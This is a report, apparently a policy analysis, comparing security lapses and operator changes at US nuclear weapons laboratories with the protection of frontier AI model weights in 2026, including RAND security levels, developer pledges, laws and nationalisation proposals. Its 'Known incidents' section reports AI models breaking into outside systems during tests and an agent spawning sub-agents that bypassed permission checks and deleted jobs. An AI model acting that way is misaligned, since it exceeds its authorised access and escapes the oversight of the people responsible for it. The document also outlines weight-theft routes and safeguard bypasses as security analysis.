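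The laboratory also had far fewer disks to lose than in 2003, when it tracked 87,000 items. According to *Testimony of Dr. Michael R. Anastasio* (2008), it had nearly 12,000 when LANS took over in June 2006 and about 3,900 in August 2008. About nine-tenths of the reduction therefore happened while the university still ran the laboratory.

But incidents rose from 14 to 18 a year while the university was getting rid of most of its disks. The most likely reason is that staff discovered old losses as they counted and moved the disks, as they did with the nine items in 2003. Once they had finished and security specialists were looking after the remaining disks in central libraries, there would have been fewer old losses to find.

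The shutdown that began in July 2004 fits this explanation well. It covered eight months of fiscal 2005, the year with the most incidents, when staff were searching for problems. It ended four months before the start of the first year with few incidents.

Changes in reporting rules probably pushed the count up. *CREM monitoring* (2005), a conference paper on tracking classified removable media, reports that the department widened its definition of these items and required weekly counts of them after the losses of 2004. But the firings of 2004 may have pushed the count down by making employees less willing to report mistakes. GAO did not test this possibility, because it checked only that the data looked reasonable and did not analyse trends.

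The Energy Secretary's compliance order cannot explain any of the fall, because he issued it 12 days after GAO's series ended.

The dates are also evidence against the change of operator as the main cause of the fall in incidents. Even if all five incidents in fiscal 2006 happened in the university's eight months and none in LANS's four, which is the assumption most favourable to LANS, the university's rate would still have been less than half its fiscal 2005 rate. The fall therefore began before the handover, and LANS at most kept the number low.

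The university had known since April 2003 that it would have to compete for the contract, and the count rose for the next two years. The extra searching makes that rise hard to interpret, so the figures do not rule out that the threat of losing the contract improved the university's performance before the handover.

### What LANS changed

LANS made security changes on its first day. Anastasio (2007), in *Testimony of Michael Anastasio*, told Congress that he had created the post of chief security officer, reporting to him, and raised the head of safeguards and security to associate director. He had also split a division with a history of security problems and given both parts new leaders. The archivist who took secrets home worked in one of those new divisions until the end of August 2006, three months after the reorganisation.

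The larger changes came after the discovery that October of the documents the archivist had taken. The laboratory physically disabled more than 5,800 USB ports and 1,400 ports of another type, and LANS's board created a security committee. Random searches near security areas rose from about 10 a day to more than 200. These measures addressed the way she had removed the secrets, but LANS took them under pressure from a scandal, and the university might have done the same under that pressure.

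Danielle Brian of the Project On Government Oversight said early in 2007 that "nothing has really changed at Los Alamos after all" (*Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian before House Energy and Commerce Subcommittee*). That was premature, since LANS had run the laboratory for less than a year.

Inspectors later judged LANS more favorably. In September 2008 they gave the laboratory their highest rating in five areas, including the guards and security systems, according to Anastasio. They rated two areas as needing improvement, including the protection of classified matter, where failures had led to most of the laboratory's scandals.

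Several federal changes happened at the same time. The department and NNSA had ordered their sites to convert classified computers so that users could not write to portable media, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Diskless Conversion Project helping Lab manage information security risk* (2008). LANS did this work, but any operator would have had to. The Energy Secretary had also replaced the head of NNSA. The new head, who had chosen LANS as the winning bidder, acknowledged that dissatisfaction with security at Los Alamos was a primary reason for the replacement (D'Agostino (2007), in *Security at Los Alamos National Laboratory*).

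According to GAO, the laboratory traced 76 percent of its past problems with information and computer security to inadequate policies, procedures or management controls. This finding supports the case for new management, since new managers can change all of these. But the old managers could have changed them too, and the laboratory's analysis does not show that LANS did it better.

### Livermore under nearly the same owners

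Livermore is the closest comparison. According to *LLNL contract* (Dawson, 2007), the same four organisations that ran Los Alamos led the new team at Livermore, but with Bechtel as lead partner instead of the university. George Miller stayed on as Livermore's director.

In April 2008 the department's independent inspectors staged a mock attack on Livermore. The attackers defeated the guards and reached the simulated nuclear material, according to POGO's *Livermore Mock Terrorists Exercise Ends in Debacle*. Guards communicated poorly, failed to take up their assigned positions and were slow to put on chemical masks. An armoured vehicle with a multi-barrelled machine gun, which the site's plan treated as essential, had many technical faults. Aloise and colleagues reported in March 2009 that the inspectors gave Livermore their lowest rating for both its guards and its protection of classified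 matter.

The new operator had inherited many of these weaknesses. The university had held no full exercise after December 2006, although the department required one every year. Federal staff had rated Livermore's security satisfactory in every area in September 2007, the university's last month as operator. The government's decision to remove the most dangerous nuclear material from Livermore had also lowered morale, and some experienced employees had left.

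But officials from the laboratory, its federal site office and the department agreed that the change of operator had made things worse. Employees had focused on safety and what would happen to their pensions, and the transition had helped delay the annual exercise. The handover at Los Alamos had also delayed an inspection that might have exposed serious weaknesses.

Livermore improved quickly after the failure, and its guards succeeded in all four full-scale exercises held in August and November 2008. The extra training increased guards' overtime by 30 percent and left a budget shortfall of $5.5 million, which NNSA covered. The operator had not changed between April and August, so the recovery must have had other causes. The most obvious possible causes are the failed test, the extra practice and federal help.

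NNSA also reduced the company's fee for fiscal 2008 from a possible $53.7 million to $37.7 million, partly because of the failed inspection, according to POGO's *Livermore Lab Has to Pay for Safety and Security Problems*. The company earned only 9 percent of the fee available for safe and secure operations. This gave it a financial reason to improve, but the guards had already performed well in exercises months before NNSA settled the fee.

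Livermore had gone through similar cycles under the university. In 1999 inspectors gave its protection of classified matter the lowest possible rating, and six months later they found it satisfactory. Its method of assessing vulnerabilities was deficient in 1999, a model for other sites in 2000 and deficient again in 2008. Livermore corrected serious weaknesses without a new operator, but it did not sustain the corrections.

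### Sandia and NNSA's own offices

Los Alamos and Sandia both lost track of disks in 2004. On 30 June, Sandia employees reported a missing floppy disk that a military organisation had supplied, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia Labs searches for missing floppy disk*. The laboratory said the disk apparently contained no weapons data. Sandia's staff discovered the loss during a full inventory and reported it at once, whereas two employees at Los Alamos falsified their inventory.

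When the Department of Energy halted work with classified removable media in July 2004, the Energy Secretary wanted to be able to hold specific individuals responsible for future problems, according to the department's *Energy Secretary Abraham Directs Complex-Wide Stand-Down of Classified Operations* (2004).

Sandia stopped work with classified removable electronic media (CREM) for about six weeks, tightened its accounting and gave extra training to employees who handled the media, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia restarts CREM operations* (2004). Its staff accounted for all of some 14,000 items, and an NNSA team verified the inventory. Sandia kept the same operator until 2017, so it evidently could put its records in order without changing operators, although the inventory could not show whether anyone had copied a disk.

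During the same exercise, NNSA (2004) announced a discrepancy in the government's own records, involving three electronic copies of a classified document at the agency's Albuquerque offices. The lapses at Los Alamos were more frequent and more serious, but poor tracking of disks was a wider problem that a new contractor at one laboratory could not solve.

### Why competition may not improve security

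Economists have long proposed competitive bidding as a way to discipline a monopoly. When a government needs only one operator, companies can compete for the contract, and the winner has to perform well or lose it at renewal. In *Franchise Bidding for Natural Monopolies* (1976), Oliver Williamson argued that this works badly when the winner gains knowledge and equipment that its rivals lack. Several companies may bid at first, but by renewal the incumbent's advantage makes it hard to replace. He described how Oakland, California, awarded a cable television franchise to a low bidder that then fell behind on its promises. The city renegotiated the terms and kept the company.

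The weapons contracts avoid part of this problem, because the government owns the site and most of the staff transfer to the new operator. But the staff bring their habits with them, which limits what replacing the operator can change. The incumbent also still has some advantage, since the University of California was part of the winning team in both Los Alamos competitions.

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom identified a different problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). When an employee divides limited attention between two tasks and the employer can measure only one, a larger bonus for the measured task draws effort away from the other. If the neglected task is valuable enough, the employer may do better to pay a fixed salary.

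NNSA can easily count completed plans and inspections, but it cannot easily tell whether guards would stop an attack or whether an employee has copied a file. Livermore's operator reported completing all the required tests of its armoured vehicle. Those tests measured how quickly officers reached the gun and positioned it, but not how well it would work in different attacks.

Los Alamos had a similar problem. For fiscal 2007, NNSA offered LANS more than $1 million to finish correcting security weaknesses on schedule, according to GAO. LANS missed the target. The next year NNSA offered up to $357,000 for closing corrective plans quickly and on time, while inspectors found that some plans had not properly identified the causes of the weaknesses. A larger reward for speed could have made the plans' shortcomings worse.

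Under this theory, performance pay could still be useful for security. NNSA could pay for results in realistic mock attacks, and it penalised both laboratories heavily when outsiders exposed their failures. But a new operator paid on the same measures as its predecessor has much the same incentives.

### The interventions compared

| Intervention | What it changed | Evidence of effect | Other possible causes |
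|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown at Los Alamos, 2004–05 | Work practices, number of disks and who stored them | Incidents fell from 18 to 5 the year after it ended | Earlier cuts in disks; a federal order to count them; less willingness to report |
| Stand-down at Sandia, 2004 | Accounting and training, under the same operator | Staff accounted for all 14,000 or so items | Sandia had already taken a full inventory in June, before the order |
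| LANS replaces the university, 2006 | Owners, senior managers and fee | Incidents stayed low; inspection ratings were mostly good by 2008 | The shutdown; reaction to the archivist's case; new federal rules |
| Compliance order at Los Alamos, 2007 | A list of required work with a deadline and daily fines | LANS finished on time, but GAO still found weaknesses in the classified network | LANS had already begun some of the work |
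| New operator at Livermore, 2007 | Owners and fee; the director stayed | Failed a mock attack within seven months | Inherited weaknesses; plans to remove nuclear material |
| Extra exercises at Livermore, 2008 | Guards' training and testing, under the same operator | Guards succeeded in four full-scale exercises | Federal experts; extra money; the prospect of a lower fee |
| Guards at Y-12 moved under the operator, 2012 | The guards' employer | Complaints about alarm equipment remained unresolved for years | Repairs and retraining at the same time; a faulty equipment upgrade |
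| One operator for Y-12 and Pantex, 2014 | Owners and shared management | No public measure of security before and after | Equipment upgrades and the response to the break-in |
| Triad replaces LANS, 2018 | All of the university's partners, and a smaller fee | Incidents reached a three-year high in fiscal 2019; physical security ratings stayed good | Rapid hiring; more plutonium work; changes in reporting |

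The clearest improvements came after sites worked on a specific weakness, for example by counting disks or making guards practise. Sandia and Livermore made such improvements without changing operator. Comparing sites that changed operator with sites that did not is unfair, because the government changed operators mainly at troubled sites and often for reasons unrelated to security. Those sites might have deteriorated further under their old operators, and the public evidence cannot rule that out.

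### What the public record leaves out

The department classifies most of its detailed security inspections, so outsiders depend on GAO's summaries, redacted evaluations and whatever the people involved choose to quote. The favourable ratings at Los Alamos in 2008, for example, became public through the director's testimony, which cited a draft report. GAO's yearly series stops in June 2007, and NNSA's later evaluations provide no comparable count for judging Triad.

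Ratings are also an unreliable substitute for incidents, since Los Alamos, Livermore and Y-12 all received high ratings shortly before serious failures.

An incident count also leaves out losses that nobody discovers. Police found the archivist's documents by accident, and members of Congress worried that other breaches had gone unnoticed, according to Concerned Citizens for Nuclear Safety's *Congress Investigates LANL Security Breaches*. Counting missing disks also measured less of the risk as the laboratory moved secrets to a network whose files it had not inventoried.

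Reports of lost or stolen nuclear material call for the same caution. Los Alamos reported no loss or theft of plutonium or uranium between October 2002 and June 2007, under either operator. But one vault there held more than 11,000 containers, and GAO reported that nobody had checked them all in over a decade. In another case, staff recorded a new container late, and the department's Inspector General concluded that someone could have taken the material and left no record that it had existed.

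## How frontier AI model weights are protected in 2026

Someone can copy an AI developer's model weights, its most valuable secret, without removing anything from its inventory, as Wen Ho Lee and the archivist did with files at Los Alamos. The leading American developers have built defences against criminals, but Anthropic, which publishes the most about its security, admits that it could not stop a capable state. American lawmakers have mostly required developers to describe their defences without setting a minimum standard.

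### Why weights are worth stealing

A model's weights are the numbers, possibly trillions of them, that a developer adjusts during training until the model performs well and then stores as files. A thief with the files, suitable software and enough chips can run the model without paying to train it, and the developer cannot switch the copy off. Theft matters only for closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, because companies such as DeepSeek already publish theirs.

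A thief would also escape many of the safeguards. Developers often block dangerous requests with separate programs that check a model's inputs and outputs, and those programs are not part of the weights. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic offered one set of weights as two products. Fable 5, the public version, had broader blocking filters than Mythos 5, which Anthropic limited to invited users because of its skill at hacking. Anyone who stole the public model's weights would therefore also have the restricted model.

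Potential thieves of model weights range from single employees to intelligence services. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to counter foreign spies. Insiders have already stolen other AI secrets. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing confidential documents about the company's AI chips and data centres. Prosecutors said he had pasted the material into a notes app on his work laptop and uploaded it to a personal account.

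Every extra copy of the weights gives a thief another target. In February 2026 Anthropic said it offered its main models through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services as well as its own. In a May 2025 talk, *Security*, the speaker said some weights were still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, but expected developers to increasingly confine them to data centres.

### Distillation

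A rival can also acquire some of a model's abilities without stealing anything. In distillation, the rival sends the model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) describes a September 2026 warning about this from the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA. *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (eSecurity Planet, 2026) reports that the agencies accused six Chinese companies of using large-scale distillation against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

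Distillation gives a rival only an imitation of the model it would get by stealing the weights. The developer can also watch for distillation, because the rival has to send its questions through the developer's own service. But securing the weights does not prevent distillation, because the model still has to answer paying customers. Anthropic's main defence is to shorten or rewrite its models' reasoning text, so that rivals have less to learn from. In August it admitted that these defences were "not yet highly robust".

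Anthropic also expects that as developers check their customers more strictly and block more attempts to copy models through distillation, stealing the weights will become more attractive by comparison.

### RAND's five security levels

The usual yardstick for weight security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), in which Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, mostly researchers at the RAND Corporation, defined five levels. Each level refers to the kind of attack that a developer's defences should withstand:

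| Level | Attack | Approximate resources of the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | One person for several days, with up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Opportunistic efforts by professionals | One skilled person for several weeks, with up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals for several months, with up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking organisations | 100 people with varied skills for a year, with up to $10 million |
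| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 experts for several years, with up to $1 billion |

The report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack model weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report. These include much more than hacking over the internet.

Nobody has yet shown that a commercial developer can reach SL5. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a task force with more than 50 participants, including AI companies, data-centre operators and national security officials, is working on a standard for it. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published a first version, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in May. A system that met the standard "could plausibly thwart" the strongest attacks, but is not guaranteed to.

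The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) contains 43 controls and aims for SL5 by 2028 or 2029. It starts with buildings, hardware and staff because developers have to plan these years ahead. A company that wants SL5 in 2029 therefore cannot wait for a theft before starting. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* calls for a national effort to reach that level.

### What developers promise

In May 2025 Anthropic introduced more than 100 controls, which it calls ASL-3 protections, aimed mainly at sophisticated attackers who do not work for states. The company's numbering is separate from RAND's. By April 2026 Anthropic was highlighting ten controls. For example, a second employee must approve access to weights, staff computers run only approved software, and users with special privileges must log in again every hour. The August report also listed ten controls, but Anthropic blacked out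 caveats on six.

Anthropic said that ASL-3 did not cover "sophisticated insiders" or states with novel methods of attack. It defined sophisticated insiders as those who have continuing access to systems that process weights, or can request temporary access. The definition therefore depends on access, not skill. The Los Alamos archivist used a portable drive and an office printer, but someone in her position at Anthropic, working beside machines that held weights, would count as a sophisticated insider.

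Anthropic has also weakened its longer-term promises. It had committed to pause development if it could not put the required protections in place in time. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company dropped this commitment in 2026 and turned SL4 into a recommendation for the whole industry, though it did not lower any existing protection. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends that developers reach roughly SL4 when their models could replace the scarce experts needed for new biological weapons, or automate AI research. Anthropic itself promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections and to fund "moonshot" research on security against the strongest attackers. It had started two such projects by April, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*.

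Anthropic argues that if it stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace. That is a reasonable argument against pausing alone, but a weaker one against committing to SL4, because a company can improve its security without stopping altogether.

Other developers have made different promises:

- **Google:** In its *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025, Google DeepMind recommended roughly SL2 for models that could give serious help with biological or computer attacks, SL3 for those that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for those that could automate it.
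- **OpenAI:** Its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 does not use RAND's levels. OpenAI requires its own "High" standard of security for models with "High" capabilities, and says it will halt development of a "Critical" model until it has specified adequate controls.
- **xAI:** In August 2025 it set out to protect its models from a motivated attacker who was not backed by a state.

According to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), the Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that security reviews had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies, said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

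Anthropic objected that RAND had done the assessments without access to Anthropic's internal systems. That is a good reason to doubt the exact rating, since outsiders cannot easily tell whether a control works. But Anthropic had already said in August that neither it nor any other frontier developer could withstand the most capable states, so the two agree on the main weakness.

Better protection would slow the companies down as well as cost them money. Rosen suggests isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and giving fewer employees access, among other measures (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). All three would affect researchers who train and test models every day. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the government should require the companies to do "a lot more".

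### A limit on outgoing data

One of Anthropic's controls limits how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold its model weights. Because the weights are very large, a thief would need longer to extract them under this limit and would be easier to detect.

A model with one trillion weights, each stored in two bytes, takes up two terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Sending it over an outgoing link limited to one megabit (a million bits) per second takes 16 million seconds, or about 185 days. Over an ordinary one-gigabit link, it takes less than four and a half hours.

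A bandwidth limit is an engineered control, like disabling USB ports, which Los Alamos did after the archivist's case. It slows down a thief with a valid password as much as one without, unless the thief can change the limit. The draft SL5 standard therefore calls for a physical limit on bandwidth, which should hold even if the other defences fail.

The limit is hard to keep low on a system that serves customers. If a service generates a million tokens (short pieces of text) per second at four bytes each, it needs about 32 megabits per second for its answers alone. A thief who could use that whole capacity would need less than six days to copy the weights. Compressing each weight from 16 bits to four would cut the time by three-quarters but somewhat reduce the model's quality.

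Other routes avoid the link. Someone could carry two terabytes out on a pocket-sized drive, a danger that Baker and Hamilton described at the weapons laboratories in 2000. Someone with a stolen access key can use the model without moving it. A developer also has to send weights to new data centres, and a thief might intercept or redirect an approved transfer.

The limit also doesn't protect ideas. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers the techniques that make models better. An employee can give some of these away in a short conversation or by letting someone see a screen. The report lists 44 ways to attack them and proposes a separate set of five security levels.

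### Known incidents

The best-known loss of weights involved a model that Meta had already shared with approved researchers. Someone posted the LLaMA weights online in early 2023, about a week after Meta announced that it would give researchers access. More recent incidents at the leading closed developers have involved misuse of models, and there is no public evidence that anyone took the weights.

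In April 2026 Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had obtained an access key through a software flaw. They used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the route had been open for several weeks. Anthropic closed it the day it found out and said nobody had taken weights or customer data.

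The models themselves have become a security problem. According to Hiscott and Hendrycks's *AISN #78* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI software, during an internal test. Anthropic then reported three cases in which its models had entered real computer systems during tests run by an outside company. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company now has to guard against its own models escaping as well as people breaking in.

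Anthropic had begun a company-wide security effort in April, before those cases came to light. It reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold model weights, set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default, and moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. It says that its internal security did not contribute to the three July cases, but that it had neglected tests in its monitoring, especially those run by outsiders.

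In another case, an Anthropic employee gave an AI agent a task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources, and the agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks. Nobody was monitoring them, and Anthropic discovered the problem only because one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Copying a file would not have drawn attention in the same way.

The public also depends on developers to disclose such cases. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, Rep. Casar's office complained that the company had not fully answered questions about its security incidents, including which ones it had disclosed to a government body and which internal systems a compromised model could reach.

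### Who sets the requirements

Several governments now regulate how large developers manage risk, but few of their rules deal with weights directly. The table's dates for the state laws come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), and its dates for the White House accord come from Reuters.

| Rule | What developers have to do | Status in December 2026 |
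|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish how they protect unreleased weights from theft and tampering; report critical safety incidents within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish safety frameworks; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Meet requirements similar to California's, with yearly independent audits from 2028 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |
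| European Union's AI Act | Provide adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and the equipment they run on | Binding, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| European code of practice | Name the attackers they intend to resist and protect unreleased weights accordingly | Voluntary, but signatories can use it to show compliance with the Act |
| White House accord of September 2026 | Form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December | Voluntary; minimum standards for internal controls due by 31 January 2027 |

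The state laws mainly require developers to disclose plans they chose themselves. A company with SL2 security could comply with that part of California's SB 53 by describing its security honestly. The law also treats the theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. A developer might therefore have no duty under SB 53 to report that a foreign intelligence service had copied its best model.

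The European code is more specific. Signatories should keep a register of every copy of unreleased weights, encrypt stored copies and control access to them, or achieve the same protection by other means. They have to plan for insiders and for outside attackers who do not work for states, but the code does not set a RAND security level.

No federal rule appears to govern how American developers in general protect their weights. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but in May it said it would not enforce the rule. Congress later told the Pentagon to draw up security requirements for the AI it buys, but these would apply to developers only through defence contracts. Forkast's *White House AI framework excludes open-weight models from federal security review* describes another federal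 programme, on which companies were briefed in August 2026, but it is voluntary and covers model testing.

The six companies that agreed to hire auditors under the White House accord are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Their deadline is a month before the deadline for the minimum standards, so the first auditors may have to start without those standards. The accord's effect on weight security will depend on whether the standards cover it, and on whether the auditors test the defences or only read the companies' descriptions of them.

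### Weights on government systems

Some weights are already inside the nuclear weapons complex. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that it and Microsoft would install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos that researchers from Livermore and Sandia would share. The laboratory planned to run the model on a classified network. The security of that copy therefore depends partly on Triad and on NNSA's oversight.

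Insiders are probably the main danger to the model, as they are to the laboratory's other classified data. GAO's 2009 audit found that Los Alamos was poorly equipped to detect misuse by insiders, but the public record does not show how the laboratory protects OpenAI's weights today.

Anthropic has also placed models on government systems. According to its February 2026 risk report, it supplied Claude Gov, a version of Claude adapted for national security work, through Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds. Users needed at least a Secret clearance and had to work from approved networks. Anthropic did not monitor how they used the model, so it would have relied on the government or Amazon to notice an insider misusing the model.

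## Replacing operators or prescribing controls for model weights

The government could replace the operator of Los Alamos because it owned the laboratory. It owns neither the leading AI companies nor their weights, so it would have to acquire a company or start its own project before it could choose an operator. It could instead leave the weights with their developers, prescribe how to protect them and send inspectors to test the protection. Some advocates of such mandatory controls have worked out who would inspect and what the penalties would be. Most advocates of public ownership have aims other than security.

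### Proposals for government ownership

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) propose that the government take over the two companies if investors lose faith in them, and run their research like a national laboratory and their computing like a public utility. Staff would get civil-service pay, which would make this a fuller government takeover than at Los Alamos, where a contractor employs the staff. Schneier and Sanders base their case on public benefit and do not say that the government would guard weights better. They also want the most important models to become more open, which could conflict with keeping weights secret. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control.

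Proposals closer to the Los Alamos model are more modest. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* recommends a federally funded research centre, the same legal form as Los Alamos, to give the Commerce Department technical expertise. The centre could recruit from the same pool of people as industry, but it would not be intended to take over companies' weights. MITRE, a nonprofit research company, has asked the government to invest in "federal frontier labs", according to ExecutiveGov's *MITRE Says US Government Should Invest in AI Research Grand Challenges*. *National Security Case for AI* (2024) argues that publicly owned and operated AI infrastructure would serve national security better than dependence on a few large companies.

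*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) describes security at the leading developers as far below what they would need against a determined state. But it warns that a national project built from existing components could bring Chinese sabotage tools into its data centres, and that moving the supply chains to America would take years. New owners would inherit that supply-chain problem, much as LANS inherited the open computer ports at Los Alamos.

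Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) examines what would happen if the government put the development of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities into one project under its control, in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*. She takes no position on whether it should. She cites RAND's finding that companies may be unable to stop theft by well-resourced states without government help, but warns that a poorly secured project could harm national security more than the present arrangement. RAND's finding is a good argument for government help, but companies could receive that help without changing owners.

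The government could acquire control by nationalising developers, building a separate project or forming a partnership (*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, 2025). Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the Defense Production Act, which lets the president compel companies to accept defence contracts, might produce much the same result as nationalisation, though whether the act could work this way is disputed. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a partnership between the United States and its allies, and compares it to the Joint Strike Fighter, a warplane that one lead contractor builds with subcontractors from several countries. *Soft Nationalization* predicts that the government will add controls one at a time and take over companies completely only as a last resort.

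The government could also own just the site. The Energy Department has chosen four of its sites for AI data centres, according to GovWin's *Genesis Mission Launched to Address Scientific Challenges*. One is the Oak Ridge Reservation, where Y-12 stands. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests that developers work with the department's laboratories on secure computing. If the department owned the building, it could replace the company running it and leave the developer in charge of the model. But this would divide responsibility, as Y-12's former guard contract did, because the developer would maintain the software and another company the building's defences.

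In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer opposes all such control. He argues that every technological revolution brings calls for central management or public ownership in the name of safety and security.

### Proposals for mandatory controls

The most detailed plan is RAND's *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), which draws on 17 interviews and a study of how the United States enforces security in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It describes four approaches without choosing one. In the strictest, Congress would give an institute in the Commerce Department power to set and enforce security requirements for AI developers.

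The requirements would depend on how much computation a developer used to train its models. Developers that used more than 10²⁶ operations would have to meet a fixed baseline and also write a plan for resisting state attackers. Mitch and colleagues suggest a baseline of about SL3 on RAND's scale, with further goals between SL3 and SL4. Institute staff would inspect sites and interview employees, and hackers from the NSA or CISA would try to break in. Developers would have to report serious incidents within 72 hours and submit a risk report every quarter. Employees could report violations confidentially.

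A developer that failed an inspection would get a list of repairs, with perhaps 30 days for critical failures and 90 for moderate ones. If it missed the deadline, it could face these example penalties:

| Violation | Example | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Late incident report | $100,000 to $500,000 |
| Significant | Repeated failure to apply core controls | $500,000 to $10 million |
| Critical | Systemic failure or wilful negligence | From $10 million, plus about $5 million a day until the developer fixes the problem |

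The institute could also publicise the failure, or suspend training or deployment. A cap might limit total fines to 2 percent of yearly revenue, which would weaken the daily penalty. A developer with yearly revenue of $1 billion would reach the cap after two days and face no further fines for delay.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) bases its proposals on nuclear regulation. Federal agencies and the Energy Department's laboratories would sort AI into hazard levels, each with its own safeguards, and publish the levels within six months. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies, with full access to test whether safeguards protect models from theft. The examiners would also need clear authority to order repairs, which federal staff at Y-12 believed they lacked.

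The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and its allies asked Senate leaders in September for binding standards and mandatory independent audits. The group says private auditors should need government approval and cannot replace the government's authority. It also wants Congress to create a permanent enforcement office in the Commerce Department, according to Index.vn's *Americans for Responsible Innovation urges US to vet AI models*.

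AI companies have made proposals too. On 2 June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law, which Khan (2026) analyses in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. OpenAI recommended yearly outside audits, protections for unreleased weights and mandatory reports of unauthorised access to sensitive weights. The same month, Anthropic asked Congress to require independent safety tests and to let the government block dangerous releases, according to Quartz (2026). The four dangers Anthropic named, including biological weapons and loss of control, all concern what a model could do.

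A test of what a model can do does not show whether a thief could steal it. According to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026), Representative Josh Gottheimer's American AI Security Act would give the NSA full access to powerful models before release, to see whether they could help with cyberattacks or weapons. A model could pass this test without anyone checking the developer's security. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues for regulating the developer as a whole, including how it handles secret techniques and disloyal employees.

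Binding rules face political resistance. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Republican senators blocked attempts in September to speed two AI safety bills through the Senate, while companies signed the voluntary White House accord. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws.

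### How well the nuclear comparison fits

Six features of frontier AI affect how well either approach would work. The last three also apply to the weapons laboratories.

| Feature of frontier AI | Case for replacing the operator | Case for prescribed controls |
|---|---|---|
| Developers own the weights | Much weaker | Somewhat weaker |
| Several companies compete | Slightly stronger | Stronger |
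| Customers use the weights constantly | Weaker | Somewhat weaker |
| Copying a file leaves nothing missing | Weaker | Stronger, if inspectors test in advance |
| The developer has the expertise | Weaker | Somewhat weaker |
| The government lacks inspectors | Somewhat weaker | Weaker |

Ownership is the largest difference. As *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out, the government controlled nuclear technology from the start. NNSA could write security duties into a contract and reimburse the cost of meeting them. An AI developer would pay for new controls itself, so it has more reason to resist them. *AI Security Priorities* recommends sharing the cost of measures that mainly protect national security. But developers also have a commercial reason to protect their own weights, and they would pay any fine themselves.

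Competition would give the government a choice of experienced replacements, which it often lacked at the weapons sites. But a rival may be no better at security, since outside reviews put both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Competition is a stronger reason for setting common rules than for replacing operators. Mitch and colleagues argue that a company may underinvest in security if it thinks its competitors are doing the same. A rule that binds all US developers removes part of the disadvantage of spending more on security than competitors do, though not against foreign developers.

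A long shutdown does much more harm when customers depend on the work. Los Alamos kept some of its work suspended for months in 2004 and 2005, but it did not have millions of customers. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic to get a licence before exporting its Mythos and Fable models or giving foreign nationals, including its own employees, access to them. Researchers had reported a way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic disabled both models worldwide because, Mills reports, it could not quickly exclude only foreigners. The department exempted about 100 companies and agencies from the Mythos restrictions on 26 June and lifted all the controls on 30 June.

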